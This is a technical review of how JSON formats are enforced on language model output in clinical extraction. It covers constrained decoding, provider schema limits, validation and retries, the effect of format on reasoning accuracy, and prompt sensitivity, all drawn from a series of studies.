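The benchmark's score often did not reflect such changes. Llama's orders at temperature 0.7 differed between runs on all 43 tasks, yet on 22 of them every run received the same failing score. When a task requires an order, an agent fails whether it orders nothing or orders the wrong thing, although the first leaves a patient untreated and the second may treat them wrongly. Fifteen of the 22 were potassium or overdue-test tasks, which Llama never completed correctly. A developer looking only at the score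 would miss that the failures included different faults that need different repairs.

The study gives no example of an agent that passed a task every time while ordering clinically different things, so it shows only that small models fail inconsistently. Both models had fewer than ten billion parameters, and the researchers had compressed their weights to four bits, which saves memory but loses precision. When they repeated the Qwen test at temperature 0.7 with eight-bit weights, no orders went to different addresses, but orders were missing from some runs on 12 of 22 tasks. Stronger models might show none of these faults, and a newer version of MedAgentBench gives agents tools so they no longer have to write the requests themselves.

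The rates also do not apply at a temperature of 0, which the benchmark itself uses. The researchers avoided that setting because their server gave identical output at 0 when it handled one request at a time, so there would have been no variation to measure. When they added other traffic, repeated requests at 0 returned different text in 4 of 12 test conditions. They describe one of these four, in which all three versions of the answer named the same urgent action.

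## How a JSON format is enforced and where parsing fails

Developers get JSON from a language model in four ways, which they can combine.

| Method | How it works | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Asking in the prompt | The prompt describes the format | Nothing |
| JSON mode | The service restricts the output to JSON of any shape | A complete response is parseable |
| Constrained decoding against a schema | The service blocks every token that would break the schema | A complete response is schema-valid, for the schema features the service enforces |
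| Validation with retries | A program checks each response and asks again if it fails | Software never receives an invalid record, but may receive no record |

### When the prompt only asks for JSON

*Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information* (Hartnett, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the first method on five fictional notes written by two physicians. Five small open models, running on a laptop, had to copy each note into a JSON record and add the diagnoses and billing codes. Mistral returned valid JSON every time. DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 consistently wrapped theirs in a formatting tag that chat programs use to display code, and gpt-oss did so occasionally. Some responses included extra "helpful" text, and Llama 3.2 left out several commas in two responses. A person could still read these records, but a standard JSON parser would reject them.

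The prompt may have caused some of the errors, because its template was not valid JSON. The template had a comma after the last field and no closing bracket. The study's 25 responses show some of the errors that can occur, but they are too few to estimate how often.

Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, collected 3,997 responses from nine OpenAI and Anthropic models, using general-knowledge and finance questions with the schema in the prompt. Validation failed for 1,126 responses (28%), and 681 of those began with a formatting tag. A program can easily remove the tag, but only 48% of the tagged responses then passed. Most of the rest had a field that was longer than the schema allowed. The parser stops at the tag, so the error log omits this second fault, and a developer who reads only the log would overestimate how many failures removing the tags would fix.

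Prompted templates also failed in pilot runs for *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, a project that writes explanations for cancer patients whose cases a panel of specialists has discussed. The model changed headings, added sections and left out mandatory fields. The researchers switched to constrained decoding, so clinicians now need to review only the parts that vary between patients.

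### Constrained decoding step by step

Before the model starts writing, the software converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that describes every permitted text. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Earley-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Structured Decoding*, explain how the decoder uses the grammar. At each step, the software does the following:

1. It works out the grammar's state, meaning where the text so far stands in the rules. Just after an opening curly bracket, for example, a simple JSON grammar allows only a quotation mark, to start a field name, or a closing bracket, to end an empty object.
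2. It finds every token in the vocabulary that could come next in that state.
3. It sets the logits of all other tokens to minus infinity, which makes their probabilities zero.
4. It rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and the decoder selects a token as usual.
5. It updates the state and repeats the process.

The second step is the slow one, because tokens do not line up with the parts of a JSON document. One token may contain the last letters of a word and the quotation mark that closes the string. Checking the whole vocabulary every time would take too long, so some programs do much of this work in advance. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, found that one such program, XGrammar, prepared a schema in 4 to 8 milliseconds. Another, Outlines, averaged 2.0 to 4.9 seconds, depending on the model, and took 19.5 seconds for the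 most complex schema.

Suppose a model is about to label a finding in a radiology report, and the schema allows only "present", "absent" and "unknown". As before, assume each label is a single token.

| Token | Probability before blocking | Probability after blocking |
|---|---|---|
| possible | 0.60 | 0 |
| present | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| absent | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| unknown | 0.05 | 0.125 |

The three permitted tokens have a combined probability of 0.40, so the software divides each one's probability by 0.40. With greedy decoding, the model would have written "possible" without the constraint, but now it writes "present", a stronger claim.

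### Why enforcement does not make runs agree

At a temperature of 1, two runs in this example would agree 43.5% of the time without the constraint and 46.9% of the time with it. The constraint blocks one answer, but the decoder still draws at random from the other three, and the odds of "present" over "absent" stay at 2.5:1.

Under greedy decoding, the output can still flip between two almost equally likely tokens, because blocking other tokens does not widen the gap between them. Blocking can even make an answer less stable. If "possible" is by far the most likely token and "present" and "absent" are almost equally likely, the unconstrained answer is "possible" every time. Once the schema blocks "possible", a rounding difference can decide between "present" and "absent".

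A list of permitted values removes variation in wording. It would have prevented the mix of "HP" and "hypersensitivity pneumonitis" in Chen and colleagues' study, but the model could still have chosen a different disease in each run. A free-text field, such as the quoted evidence in the smoking-history record, allows far more variation. Suzuki requested a fixed schema wherever the service accepted one, but both labels and quotations still varied between runs.

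### What the main providers promise

OpenAI promises in its guide, *structured outputs*, that JSON mode will return valid JSON and that the Structured Outputs feature will return output that follows the schema. It recommends Structured Outputs wherever possible. In JSON mode, if the prompt does not ask for JSON, the model may produce spaces and line breaks until it reaches the output limit, because JSON allows any amount of blank space between elements. To help prevent this, OpenAI's service returns an error if the word "JSON" appears nowhere in the request.

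Anthropic's *Structured outputs* promises schema-valid output through constrained decoding, with several exceptions. Google's *Structured outputs* promises syntactically correct JSON and advises developers to always validate the values. Both companies support only part of JSON Schema. Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* describes an update that added numeric limits and recursive schemas, in which an object can contain others of its own kind.

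| Feature | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum and maximum for numbers | Yes, except in fine-tuned models | No | Yes |
| Recursive schemas | Yes | No | Yes |
| Optional fields | No, but a field can be null | Up to 24 | Yes |
| Fields that the schema does not list | Schema must forbid them | Schema must forbid them | Schema can allow them |
| Size of schema | Up to 5,000 fields and 10 levels | Limit on the size of the grammar | May reject very large or deeply nested schemas |

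OpenAI and Anthropic would reject the smoking-history schema shown earlier because it does not forbid extra fields. Anthropic would also reject the schema's minimum of 0 for pack-years. Anthropic's programming libraries can remove this minimum from the schema, describe it to the model in words and check the response afterwards. The request then succeeds, but the model can still write a negative number, which only the later check will catch.

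Anthropic does not guarantee that permitted values will be capitalized as they are in the schema. If a schema lists "Not satisfied", the model might return "Not Satisfied", and a program looking for an exact match would miss it. Schema enforcement also does not work with Anthropic's citation feature, which links statements to passages in a source document. Developers must not put patient information in the schema, because Anthropic stores schemas for up to 24 hours without the protection it gives to prompts and responses. A developer could break this rule by listing a patient's current medicines as the permitted values.

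Companies that resell access to models add their own limits. Databricks' *structured outputs* feature allows at most 64 fields and does not enforce length limits. A schema that works in one deployment may therefore fail in another of the same model.

### Large schemas

Constrained decoding is very effective at producing schema-valid output on short tasks. Chavan used greedy decoding to test five small open models on 14 such tasks, including extracting the details from a receipt. Without enforcement, each model produced schema-valid output on 11 to 14 tasks. When either XGrammar or Outlines enforced the schema, every model produced valid output on all 14, although some of the content was still wrong or missing.

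Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026), in *ExtractBench*, got the opposite result with commercial services and larger schemas. They had six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google extract data from 35 PDF documents: credit agreements, research papers, resumes, sports results and company financial reports. The output was valid in 107 of 210 attempts (51%) when the schema was in the prompt, but in only 77 of 210 (37%) when the researchers used the providers' schema enforcement.

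Most of this fall came from the resume schema. It gave valid output in 26 of 42 attempts when it was in the prompt, but every provider rejected it for enforcement. Without the resumes, prompting gave valid output in 81 of 168 attempts and enforcement in 77 of 168. Ferguson and colleagues suggest that constraints may also overload the model on complex schemas, but these totals give that explanation little support.

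Enforcing the format affected different companies' models differently. When the format was only requested in the prompt, the two Claude models produced valid output for 15 and 12 documents. With enforcement, each did so only for the five sports documents. GPT-5 produced no valid output for research papers when the format was only requested, but with enforcement it got 32% of their fields right.

The prompted attempts failed for several reasons:

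| Cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| Empty response | 41 |
| Comma after the last item | 31 |
| PDF over Anthropic's 100-page limit | 20 |
| Output cut off | 9 |
| Input too long | 2 |

The page limit is unrelated to JSON, so prompting produced valid output from more than 51% of the documents the services could read.

The number of fields and the length of the output predicted failure better than the depth of nesting. The financial schema, with 369 fields, never produced valid output by either method. The sports results schema was the most deeply nested, yet 90% of prompted attempts were valid. The research-paper schema had only 16 fields, but a long list of references brought the average output to about 25,000 tokens, and only 39% of attempts were valid. A hospital extracting every medicine and test result from a long admission could face the same problem, even with a short schema.

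Some of these rejections may no longer happen, because Anthropic announced support for more complex schemas on February 4, 2026, in an update to *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025). But complexity still caused rejections in *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026), which tested the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. Among requests whose schema was either accepted or rejected, the rejection rate rose from 4.5% for the simplest schemas to 91% for the most complex.

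Another 1,459 requests in that test failed because the provider allowed only 20 new grammars a minute. An earlier report of the run counted such failures as rejections and gave a rejection rate of 62%. A clinic that uses one schema for every note would rarely reach the per-minute limit, because Anthropic keeps a grammar for 24 hours after its last use. For schemas that are too complex, Anthropic recommends making optional fields required and flattening nested objects. A hospital could also split one large record into several smaller requests.

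### Truncation, refusals and reasoning

Constrained decoding ensures that each token is a valid continuation, but not that the model reaches the end of the record. If the output limit cuts off the smoking-history record after "diagnosis", the text matches the grammar so far but cannot be parsed. AWS, which resells models through Amazon Bedrock, warns that this happens even when structured outputs are enabled. A model stuck in a loop could also fill a free-text field with repeated words until it reaches the limit, because the grammar allows any text there.

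The service reports why the model stopped, so a program can check for truncation before it reads the record. Anthropic advises retrying with a higher token limit. Repeating the same request with greedy decoding and the old limit would probably cut the record off again.

A model may also refuse a request for safety reasons, and the refusal may not follow the schema. OpenAI returns the refusal in a separate field. Anthropic marks it in the stop reason but still returns a success status code, so a program that checks only the status code will try to read the refusal as a patient record. Researchers should count refusals instead of dropping them. If a model refuses notes about overdoses more often than other notes, for example, leaving them out would bias the results.

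Enforcement can also interfere with reasoning. When Hartnett and colleagues turned on schema enforcement in Ollama, the program that ran their models, the malformed JSON disappeared. But gpt-oss stopped returning anything, possibly because the grammar blocked the special markers it writes between its reasoning and its answer. DeepSeek-R1's average time per note fell from about 25 seconds to 8, and the researchers suspect that it stopped writing out its reasoning. If the constraint applies from the first token, the model has to start the record without reasoning first.

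One solution is to apply the constraint only after the reasoning ends. Another is to put the reasoning inside the record, before the answer. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* uses a schema that requires the model to write a fixed series of reasoning steps and then a care plan in one response. It uses constrained decoding because a prompt alone could not guarantee this structure.

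Jin and colleagues' format, which puts the rationale before the answer, does the same. With Anthropic's models, however, a field that asks for step-by-step reasoning may cause a refusal, so Anthropic recommends asking for a short explanation. Its service also outputs required fields before optional ones, so if the label is required and the rationale is optional, the model generates the label first, whatever their order in the schema.

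### Validation, retries and clinical standards

Validation after generation works with any model and can test rules that a schema cannot express, such as whether a quotation appears in the note. When a response fails, the program usually sends the error message back to the model and asks for a correction. The number of retries depends on the model. Verma's task had three steps, so each question needed at least three responses, and the program allowed up to three retries at each step. On the general-knowledge questions, Claude Opus 4.8 needed an average of 3.04 responses and Claude Haiku 4.5 needed 7.96.

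Shen (2026), in *Closed-Loop Validation-Repair for Healthcare Interoperability*, tested this method on medical records. Three small open models produced diagnosis codes, procedure codes and drug orders for 320 invented cases at a temperature of 0. With the schema and two examples in the prompt, 89.0% of the 960 records passed validation. After up to three rounds of correction, 99.0% passed, though the third round fixed nothing. Most errors were differences in notation. For example, the models wrote "BD" for twice a day where the schema required "BID", or "CPT_74140" where it required "74140".

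Some of the schema's rules could make a record less accurate. One record that still failed gave a dose in mg/kg/hour, a valid unit missing from the permitted list. Changing it to "mg" would have passed validation but changed the meaning of the dose. The schema also required the fields for allergy and drug-interaction checks to be true. If a model correctly returned "false" because nobody had checked, the program would reject the answer and request a correction. Shen did not measure whether the repaired records were clinically correct, so the 99.0% figure describes only their format. The validator would also accept a nonexistent code in the right format.

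Shen took some schema fields from FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard for exchanging health records, but did not test full conformance to it. *Schema-Grounded LLM Extraction for FHIR Patient Digital Twins* (Brens, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines constrained decoding with the official FHIR validator, but the figures in its results are placeholders. Neither paper shows how well constrained decoding works for complete FHIR records.

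FHIR's full schema is also recursive, because an extension to a record can contain further extensions. Anthropic's service would therefore reject it, and a developer would have to write a simpler version, then validate the model's output against the full standard. Sugihara and colleagues prefer to run this validation locally, because a provider that validates output on its own servers may not show users the detailed logs. *Integrating Medication Leaflets Utilizing FHIR and an LLM-Based Question-Answer Pipeline* used a FHIR server's validation to find missing fields and broken references, but this did not check whether the content was right.

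## Whether a format constraint changes the medical content

A schema can ensure that every record has a smoking status, but not that the status is correct. Researchers disagree about whether requiring a format makes errors more likely. Some hold that a model reasons less well when it has to write JSON. Others attribute any decline to poor prompts, or to formats that make the model answer before it has reasoned.

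### The dispute over format and reasoning

The dispute began with *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which reported that models reasoned significantly worse when they had to follow a format, and that stricter formats generally did more harm. On classification tasks, however, a required format could improve results. Gemini 1.5 Flash did much better in JSON mode on DDXPlus, a set of medical diagnosis cases, possibly because the format limited the answers it could give.

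In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt replied on behalf of .txt, a company that sells structured-output software, and objected that the JSON and plain-text prompts were not comparable. One JSON prompt included the instruction to "use the tool" but did not mention JSON, a schema or any particular tool. Kurt reran three tasks with Llama 3 8B and better prompts, and structured output scored slightly higher on each: 78% against 77% on school mathematics, 77% against 73% on joining the last letters of names, and 44% against 41% on tracking shuffled objects. The scoring method also affected the results. On one set of recorded plain-text answers, a strict text search counted 35% as correct and a more flexible search counted 61%.

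Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of blocking tokens to enforce it. Across six open models, asking for a format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by a further 1.6. Most formatted answers were shorter than the free-text ones, and correct answers became wrong most often where the length changed most. This suggests the models were cutting their reasoning short. When a model answered freely and reformatted its answer in a second request, accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened in 2. Three newer commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, usually gained accuracy with enforced JSON and never lost more than two points.

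In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), asking for JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points, while enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3 8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b (a noisy estimate) and 25.3 on Llama 3.1 8B. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites an analysis that found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. The effect evidently depends on the model, so a hospital would have to compare its own model with and without enforcement. Most of these tests used puzzles, mathematics or science questions, and Lee and colleagues note that simpler extraction tasks may show smaller effects.

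### Reasoning first, formatting second

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, tested whether enforcement does any harm when everything else stays the same. Ten open models solved problems under three arrangements:

- **JSON throughout:** the model writes one JSON record, with a reasoning field before the answer.
- **Switch to JSON:** the model reasons in ordinary text, then gives only the answer in JSON.
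- **Second model:** the model reasons in ordinary text, and Qwen3 32B puts the answer into the required format.

The researchers ran each arrangement with and without enforcement, using the same prompt. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when models had to join the last letters of four names. The ± figures are standard deviations across different wordings of the prompt, so they measure sensitivity to wording and are not confidence intervals.

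| Model | JSON throughout, not enforced | JSON throughout, enforced | Switch to JSON, not enforced | Switch to JSON, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0 ± 0 | 2.0 ± 1.4 | 53.6 ± 5.4 | 71.0 ± 3.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 75.6 ± 2.8 | 79.6 ± 2.8 | 72.0 ± 4.9 | 76.4 ± 5.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 23.1 ± 16.4 | 88.9 ± 0.3 | 87.6 ± 0.9 | 92.8 ± 0.9 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 90.4 ± 2.2 | 93.3 ± 0.5 | 93.9 ± 0.8 | 95.7 ± 0.3 |

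With a second model, Llama scored 68.7 ± 4.4 without enforcement and 71.3 ± 4.0 with it. Enforcement raised the average in all of these comparisons, although some gains were smaller than the spread between prompts. Reasoning in ordinary text first made a very large difference to Llama but no clear difference to Qwen3 8B.

Much of the benefit came from requiring exactly four letters in the answer, not from JSON itself. When Llama reasoned freely first, requiring only valid JSON left its score at 53.6%, and adding the four-letter rule raised it to 71.0%. In one case, a model listed the letters o, y, a and a but answered "oya", and the rule made it supply the missing letter.

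Some of the very low scores without format enforcement reflect formatting errors rather than poor reasoning. On school mathematics, Gemma 2 9B scored 0 when asked for JSON without enforcement, because only 0.2% of its output was parseable. With enforcement, it scored 86.7 ± 0.3.

Nguyen and colleagues also prove that enforcement cannot lower the chance of a correct answer, provided that the prompt and reasoning stay the same and the schema permits that answer. Let p be the model's original probability of writing the correct answer, and let Z_t be the total probability of the permitted tokens at step t. Enforcement changes the probability to:

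p / (Z_1 × Z_2 × … × Z_T)

Each Z is at most 1, so the result is at least p. In the earlier radiology example, enforcement helps if "present" is correct. But if the report describes the finding only as "possible", the correct answer is not on the list, so its probability falls to 0. Medical schemas can easily break the condition because clinicians often hedge.

The wording of the permitted values can also affect accuracy. In a small test on film reviews, the researchers asked for "positive" or "negative" in the prompt, but the format constraint permitted only alternatives such as "favorable" and "disappointing". Accuracy fell by 6 to 9 points across four models. It did not fall when the constraint permitted only the two words in the prompt. None of the study's tasks was medical, and its JSON records had at most two fields.

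### Clinical entities in Japanese case reports

Han, Yagahara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition*, tested enforcement on a task much closer to clinical extraction. Nine open models had to copy out each clinical expression in 433 sentences from published Japanese case reports and give it one of 109 labels. The labels distinguish, for example, a suspected finding from a confirmed one and a patient's finding from someone else's. Sentences averaged about 30 expressions each.

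The prompt always asked for JSON. In the enforced condition, the software also blocked anything that did not fit the schema, including labels outside the list. The researchers scored the results with F1, which combines precision (the share of extracted items that are right) and recall (the share of the reference items that the model found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In each cell below, the first score accepts a partial match of the copied text and the second requires an exact match. Both require the right label.

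| Model | Format requested | Format enforced | Free reasoning, then enforced answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | 0.337 / 0.218 | 0.323 / 0.207 | not tested |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.319 / 0.167 | 0.308 / 0.158 | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.273 / 0.159 | 0.270 / 0.160 | not tested |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.235 / 0.139 | 0.243 / 0.141 | not tested |
| LLM-jp-4 32B | 0.150 / 0.068 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.172 / 0.081 |
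| Med42 70B | 0.136 / 0.043 | 0.143 / 0.044 | not tested |
| LLM-jp-3.1 13B | 0.038 / 0.013 | 0.035 / 0.012 | not tested |
| SIP-jmed 13B | 0.025 / 0.014 | 0.016 / 0.003 | 0.048 / 0.023 |
| LLM-jp-3.1 1.8B | 0.017 / 0.001 | 0.013 / 0.001 | not tested |

For the seven models that do not write out their reasoning, enforcing the format changed the partial-match score by between −0.014 and +0.008. These are single runs, and the researchers give no margin of error, but enforcement clearly did not fix poor extraction.

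The results for Med42 70B show why. Without enforcement, the model used labels outside the list 569 times and gave seven answers that the software could not read. Enforcement, which rules out both problems, raised the model's precision from 0.296 to 0.338 but its recall only from 0.088 to 0.090. The model was missing about nine in ten expressions, and blocking invalid labels did little to help it find them.

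LLM-jp-4 32B and SIP-jmed 13B normally reason in text before answering. When the schema applied from the first token, LLM-jp-4 got no expressions right. The researchers then reused the free reasoning from the original runs and enforced the schema only on the answer. Both models scored higher than they had without enforcement. The models also had up to 900 extra tokens for the answer, so separating the reasoning may not explain the whole improvement.

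Leaving room to reason works only if the output limit is large enough. In a supplementary test, Qwen3.6 35B scored 0.300 with reasoning off. With reasoning on and an enforced answer, it scored 0.022, because for 310 of the 433 sentences it reached the limit before it finished reasoning. The score of gpt-oss-120b barely changed with enforcement (0.265 without, 0.263 with).

#### Training and output length mattered more

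Fine-tuning on 1,672 similar sentences made far more difference than the schema. The eight models with at least 13 billion parameters then scored between 0.882 and 0.914. Two BERT models, a smaller and older type that labels words in place instead of writing a list, scored 0.836 and 0.841.

That advantage disappeared when the researchers limited the output to 900 tokens. The eight fine-tuned models then scored between 0.817 and 0.830, below both BERT models. About a fifth of the sentences reached the limit, and these contained about half of all the expressions. The software repaired each cut-off list by keeping the complete items and closing the brackets. In a hospital, the same repair could turn a list of twelve medicines into a valid list of nine, and nothing in the record would show that three are missing.

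The prompt also excluded correct answers by telling the models not to output the Japanese word for "none", which appeared 56 times in the reference answers. Han and colleagues caution that published case reports may differ from routine clinical records, so the results may not carry over to a hospital's own notes.

### Valid records with missing content

Enforcing a format helps small models more when their main problem is the form of the answer. In Chavan's tests on 14 short tasks, enforcement made all the output schema-valid. The table shows how accurate the content was, on a scale from 0 to 1.

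| Model | Not enforced | Enforced with XGrammar |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.871 | 0.943 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.771 | 0.986 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.777 | 0.991 |
| Phi-4-mini 3.8B | 0.929 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On a shopping receipt, two models wrote prices as text, such as "$4.98", where the schema required numbers. Enforcing the schema corrected every price. Another task called for two actions, a web search and an email, but the schema required only one. Qwen3 0.6B left out the email with or without enforcement. Llama 3.2 1B included it and got full marks, although the email's body was just "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

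In the smoking-history record, enforcing the format would turn the text "30" into the number 30. But if the record allowed a list of diagnoses and the note mentioned both COPD and asthma, a list containing only COPD would still pass the format check. So would an evidence field containing "1. 2. 3."

Chavan concludes that the remaining gap in meaning depends on model size, but the evidence is thin. If the averages cover all 14 tasks, the missing email alone accounts for Qwen3 0.6B's entire remaining gap.

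Larger models also show a gap between format and content. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) tested 21 models. Each produced acceptable JSON more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right. In a smaller test of three models on audio sources, enforcing the schema changed the share of correct values by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points.

### Correct values in the wrong record

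A model can copy every value correctly and still attach some of them to the wrong patient. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) isolated this error in *Right Values, Wrong Places* by giving models all the information they needed. Each task listed 48 records in random order, with identifiers showing where each belonged. The model had to arrange them in nested JSON, which an ordinary program could do perfectly.

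On one five-level structure, Gemma 4 12B preserved 97.2% of the values but put only 53.4% in the right place, while Qwen3.5 27B preserved 99.7% and placed 99.6% correctly. Results depended on the number of records as well as model size. Smaller models solved between 10 and 20 of 24 tasks with 16 records, but none solved more than one with 48.

Of the misplaced values that the researchers could trace, 98.6% had moved with the rest of their record. Some records landed under the wrong heading, like a student listed in another class. Others landed outside the intended structure because the model closed a bracket too early or too late. A schema can prevent some of these bracket errors, but it cannot ensure that a record is under the right heading.

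Suppose a clinic extracts smoking histories for several patients in one request, and the model files patient A's record under patient B. The record looks sound because the status, pack-years and quotation all agree with one another. Searching for the quotation would reveal the mistake only if the search were limited to patient B's note, since the quotation does appear elsewhere in the input.

Two changes nearly eliminated these errors. Sorting the input into the order of the target structure kept records under the right headings, and writing each record separately with its full path, such as school, class and student, prevented the nesting errors. With both changes, three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters solved all 48 new synthetic tasks and all 48 tasks built from real protein data. The researchers did not test extraction from text, where a model must first work out which record a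 value belongs to. If a clinic sent only one patient's notes per request, the model would not mix up patients, but it could still mix up that patient's visits or admissions.

### Which errors software can catch

The table applies common checks to the invented smoking-history note, which describes an ex-smoker with COPD and 30 pack-years.

| Check | Error it catches | Error it misses |
|---|---|---|
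| Type | Pack-years given as "thirty" | Pack-years given as 20 |
| Range, from 0 to 200 | Pack-years given as 400 | Pack-years given as 80 |
| Permitted value | Status given as "ex-smoker" | Status given as "never" |
| Rule linking two fields | "Never" with 30 pack-years | "Current" with 30 pack-years |
| Quotation found in the note | An invented sentence | A real sentence that does not support the value |

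These checks test whether a value is possible, not whether it is true of this patient. Family history is a common source of plausible but wrong values. If the note also said "father had lung cancer", a record listing lung cancer as the patient's own diagnosis could quote those words exactly and pass every check. Even after fine-tuning, Han and colleagues' Med42 70B identified 92% of the findings about patients but only 41% of those about other people. It also labelled a "3" from a blood test's conversion formula as a value for the patient.

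A schema can also discard a doctor's uncertainty. If the note said "possible COPD, awaiting breathing tests" and the schema allowed only "present" or "absent", neither answer would show that the diagnosis was unconfirmed, and no later check of the record could restore that information.

#### Adding "unknown"

The obvious remedy is to allow "unknown", which gives the model a correct option when the note lacks the information. Nguyen and colleagues' proof supports this, since enforcing a schema is harmless only when the schema includes the right answer. But "unknown" is a poor substitute for "possible". If a doctor suspects COPD, recording "unknown" loses that suspicion. Han and colleagues' list has separate labels for suspected findings, and a hospital's schema could include them too.

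These studies do not measure how often models choose "unknown" when they should, or how often they choose it only because a question is hard. An extra option also adds another boundary between answers, and in Suzuki's tests of commercial models, most of the labels that changed between runs involved "Cannot determine".

#### Checking quotations

Requiring a quotation gives reviewers something to check. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked fourteen models 222 synthetic questions about heart disease and diabetes guidelines and required them to support each claim with a word-for-word quotation. Another model judged whether the quotation supported the whole claim.

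| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Claims the quotation fully supported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% |

Opus 5's quotations supported at least part of 97.7% of its claims. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the share of fully supported claims rose to 85.1%, so the model usually quoted too little. The gap may be smaller when a model extracts data from clinic records, because a single field contains a simpler claim than a sentence of medical advice.

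Quoting more text makes it more likely that the quotation includes the supporting evidence, but gives the reviewer more to read. In *Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs* (2026), a model's cited passages covered 75% of the reference evidence, and 87% of the cited text was part of that evidence. The passages made up a third of the note on average.

*VERGE* (2026), a system that extracts symptoms of early-onset colorectal cancer from clinical notes, also checks what the quotation means. Software first compares the quotation with the note. A language model then checks whether the passage describes this patient, whether it affirms or denies the symptom, and whether the timing is right. When the system marks a symptom as absent, it also searches the note for evidence that the patient had it. This could catch the father's lung cancer, which a text search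 would miss. But the second check depends on another model, so a hospital would need to compare its results with the judgments of clinicians who have read the notes.

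## What changes with the prompt and the model version

Even if a hospital makes every repeated request return identical text, the answers can still change when someone edits the prompt or the provider replaces the model. Either change alters the logits, usually by much more than rounding differences between runs do.

### Rewording the request

A test on real hospital records compared the effects of wording and temperature. Sarvari and Al-fagih (2025), in *Rapidly Benchmarking Large Language Models for Diagnosing Comorbid Patients*, asked 18 models to diagnose patients from 1,000 admissions in MIMIC-IV, a research database of anonymized hospital records. They used three prompts, though not with every model:

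- **The example prompt** asked for as many diagnoses as possible and included a detailed worked example. It told the model to use the standard disease names from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) and said it could leave out the codes.
- **The ambiguous prompt** was almost the same, but told the model only to use the ICD standard, without saying whether it wanted names or codes.
- **The detailed prompt** gave longer instructions on layout, evidence and alternative diagnoses.

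A second model, the judge, compared each answer with the patient's billing codes. The hit rate was the share of recorded diagnoses that the first model found. It excluded about half of the recorded diagnoses, mostly because the judge classified them as impossible to infer from the data.

Prompt wording made a significant difference for most models. Gemini 2 Flash missed 1.7% of diagnoses with the example prompt and 0.4% with the detailed one. OpenAI's o3-mini did slightly better with the example prompt (99.3% against 98.7%), so a prompt that suits one model may not suit its replacement. Temperature made a significant difference only for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the example prompt, which scored 99.5% at a temperature of 0 and 98.8% at the default.

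Prompt wording appeared to affect Google's MedLM the most. It scored 98.7% with the ambiguous prompt and 92.9% with the example prompt. But the study lists two dates for MedLM, ten months apart, so the model may have changed between tests.

#### Stable accuracy, different answers

D'Amario, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Stability Beyond Accuracy in Small Open-Source Medical Large Language Models*, counted how many individual answers changed, which hit rates do not show. They ran six small medical models with greedy decoding on 91 multiple-choice questions about hormone disorders in children, then changed the wording slightly, removed the letters A to E from the options, or moved the model to another machine. The table shows how often the four best models kept the same answer.

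| Model | Prompt reworded | Option letters removed | Different machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 64% | 48% | 60% |
| Diabetica-7B | 70% | 51% | 75% |
| Diabetica-o1 | 52% | 48% | 63% |
| Meditron3-8B | no output | 35% | 45% |

HuatuoGPT answered 35% of questions correctly with either wording, although about 33 of its 91 answers changed. Some changes replaced one wrong option with another, and the rest were split evenly between right answers that became wrong and wrong answers that became right. A developer who checked only accuracy would have concluded that the new wording made no difference.

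These models were weak, and guessing would get 20% right, so many of their answers were probably close calls. Stronger models may be steadier. Three reviewers without medical training also identified the option selected in each response by hand, which may have added some disagreement. The second machine had a different GPU model and a newer version of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running calculations on GPUs. The researchers attribute the differences to CUDA, but their test cannot separate its effect from that of the GPU.

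#### Typing errors and missing words

Clinicians and patients also change the input by accident. In *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, Joshi, Mehta and colleagues (2026) added typing errors, replaced words with similar-sounding ones (such as "decease" for "disease"), or deleted words. They tested a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT, an older type of medical model, on judging the emotion in tweets and sorting medical abstracts by disease. The GPT and Llama models also answered questions about clinical notes.

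Performance improved or fell by less than 5% in 151 of 270 comparisons, and fell by more than half in 15. Many of these comparisons apply different metrics to the same answers. When the researchers counted each combination of model, task and error only once, 72 comparisons remained. Performance held steady or improved in 40 of these and fell by more than half in 4, and in all 4 the error was deleted words. A model can often work out a misspelled word from context but may be unable to recover a missing one.

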